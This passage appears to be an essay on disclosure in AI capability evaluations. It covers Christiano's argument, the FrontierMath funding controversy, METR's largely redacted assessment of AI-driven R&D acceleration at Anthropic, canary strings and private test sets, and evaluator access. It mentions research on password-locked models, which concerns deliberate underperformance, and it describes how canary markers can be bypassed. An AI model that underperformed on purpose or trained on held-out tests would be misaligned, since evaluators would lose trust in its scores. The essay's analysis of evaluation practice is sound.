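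Another commenter pointed out that a reader can reject both of these claims and still accept Christiano's main one. Christiano argued that developers who underestimate a model won't take enough precautions with it, and that governments react mainly to what AI can already do. He thought better understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress. He reasoned that the people pushing AI forward already understood the models well and were working hard enough to get diminishing returns, whereas everyone else had a lot to learn.

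This is still a good argument for publishing results and scores, but a weaker one for publishing tasks and graders. In 2023 Christiano said that recent progress had come mainly from scale and more efficient models, and hadn't depended much on researchers' detailed knowledge of what models could do. Since then, developers have started buying tasks and graders in bulk for RL, so a published suite that provides information about one model could also be used to train the next.

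### When a capability test helps safety

The replies to Christiano are also relevant to whether writing capability tests counts as safety work. One commenter suggested asking what people would have tried anyway. If the public is about to give a model some reckless goal, trying it first in a controlled setting is clearly an improvement, but building a more capable agent than anyone else would have built is probably a bad idea.

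This is a sensible standard, but it conflicts with good elicitation. An evaluator who uses only an ordinary harness may conclude that a dangerous model is safe. METR's guidelines are therefore for evaluators to find and fix the failures that a determined team would fix, which produces a better agent. The evaluator can reduce the conflict by publishing the score and keeping the improved harness private, though readers then can't tell how much of the score is due to the harness.

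Another commenter worried that developers would compete for the highest score on a test of dangerous abilities, to prove that they had the most capable model. The commenter suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all the models. The evaluations team replied that it had done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task. Combining results this way makes it harder to rank the companies, but a government might need to know which company's model is a concern.

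One commenter also asked what evaluators should do if an evaluation ever produced a large improvement over the state of the art. The commenter was happy for sharing to continue but wanted evaluators to be ready to reconsider it. Evaluators would have to decide before publishing, since nobody can withdraw a method that others have already copied.

### FrontierMath and the developer that had the answers

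FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had funded the work. It kept nearly all the problems private so that they wouldn't end up in training data. The funding became public on 20 December, when Epoch AI added an acknowledgement to its paper. OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3 the same day.

In January 2025, after criticism online, Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding until around the time of the o3 announcement. It also confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved.

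Even a developer that kept such a promise would have an advantage over its rivals, because it could use the problems to choose between versions of a model or to decide which kinds of mathematics to buy training data for. Epoch AI responded by preparing 50 more problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. OpenAI can still see what these questions cover, and it could pay mathematicians to solve them.

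A set of 50 would also reveal only a large advantage. Suppose a model scores 35% on 250 problems whose solutions the developer has and 25% on the 50 whose solutions it lacks. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.35 × 0.65/250 + 0.25 × 0.75/50) ≈ 0.068

so the gap is 10 ± 13 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Few people consider mathematics dangerous, so the harm was mostly to confidence in the scores. The same arrangement would be more worrying for a test of hacking or AI research. A company would have the tasks and could train on them, while the independent researchers who might notice a problem would have only the score.

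### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an outside evaluator, assessed whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with its researchers. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models, and it couldn't publish most of the evidence it saw.

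METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR was confident that growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. On those figures, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance.

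The acceleration may not extend to messier work. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautioned it might apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR's staff disagreed somewhat among themselves.

Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

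*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the redacted parts. METR could say that it had found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year, but it could not give its full reasons. This is a hard case for any disclosure rule, because the details that would help a government judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue would also help a rival learn which shortages Anthropic had avoided, and how.

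The conclusion was informative even without the evidence. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the paper on password-locked models, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This supports Christiano's argument. People who follow AI closely had underestimated the speed-up, and a single number changed many minds without giving rivals anything to train on. Mowshowitz himself wasn't surprised. He points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

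But a published conclusion can also mislead without its details. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than a factor of 2. A reader might have imagined anything from 1.2 to 1.9. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

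The difference was relevant to safety. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Private tests, markers and delays

A private test set is the usual way to stop developers from training on a suite. It makes some work for the evaluator, who has to run the test for everyone else, and it prevents outsiders from checking the test for mistakes. OpenAI found the serious flaws in SWE-bench Verified by reading the tasks and their tests. If those had been private, the benchmark's creators would have had to find the flaws.

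Keeping a test private doesn't hide it completely. To test a closed model, an evaluator normally has to send the tasks to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. A contract can forbid this, but an outsider can't easily check whether the developer complies. Even if the tasks stay secret, a developer could read the description of the suite and pay someone to write similar tasks, which may be almost as good for training.

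Markers take much less effort. The evaluator puts a unique string, often called a canary, in every file of the test. Developers can then search their pretraining data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, the developer probably missed some of those documents.

Marker strings help developers avoid training on the tasks by accident. They don't work if someone translates a task or copies it to a web page without the string, and they rely on developers wanting to filter. A developer who wants the tasks for RL can ignore the string, or search for it to find them. Marker strings therefore suit public tests of harmless skills better than tests of dangerous ones.

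Delaying the release of the tasks gives safety researchers some time before developers can train on them. How much the release speeds up developers' training depends on how soon they could have built something equivalent themselves. If they could write their own version in four months, publishing after six months gives them little, while publishing after two brings their training forward by up to two months.

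Delaying the score does more harm, because it goes out of date. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 131 days, then after a six-month delay the newest agents could handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as those in the published result. It would usually be better to publish the score immediately and the tasks later. Researchers could still check the tasks for errors, but by then they may be too easy for the best models.

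### Scores without tasks, and evaluators with access

Companies are starting to publish more measurements without the material behind them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released their pretraining losses, a kind of data that Kaplan says AI companies rarely share. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds three more measurements: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. None of these gives a competitor a task or a grader. They may still encourage competition, and readers have to trust the company's choice of what to measure.

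That trust isn't always justified. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on internal evaluation suites and a survey of how staff used its models, but included only summaries of the results, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and because METR's earlier research had found that people often answer such surveys inaccurately.

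Letting selected evaluators see the private evidence is the best available check on such summaries. Anthropic now gives a METR team access similar to an employee's and also works with SecureBio and Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the companies they evaluate. METR accepts no payment for this work, but Chan and Huamani note that AI companies give it access to models and free usage. A company could withdraw these if it disliked the results, though METR has still criticised Anthropic's reports.

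This remedy takes a lot of staff time, and the public still has to rely on one team's judgement. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. A second team with the same access could draw its own conclusions before reading METR's. Comparing the two sets of conclusions would show how much they depend on interpretation.

Giving more organisations access also creates more places from which the evidence could leak. If ten more organisations received it and each had an independent 2% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and that in May attackers probed its systems. In the May incident, they tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake.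 METR believes that the attackers got nothing sensitive in either case.

A British parliamentary committee is now seeking this kind of access. In November it asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the information could accelerate other developers, but accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that this risk justified not publishing the report, but did not justify keeping it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

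Byrne's distinction is a good one, because giving a few MPs a confidential copy wouldn't speed up anyone's research unless it leaked. The MPs would probably need technical advisers to understand it, which would add to the risk of a leak. The secrets will also lose value as rivals catch up, so Anthropic could commit to publishing the redacted evidence on a fixed date, though White's letter didn't offer one.
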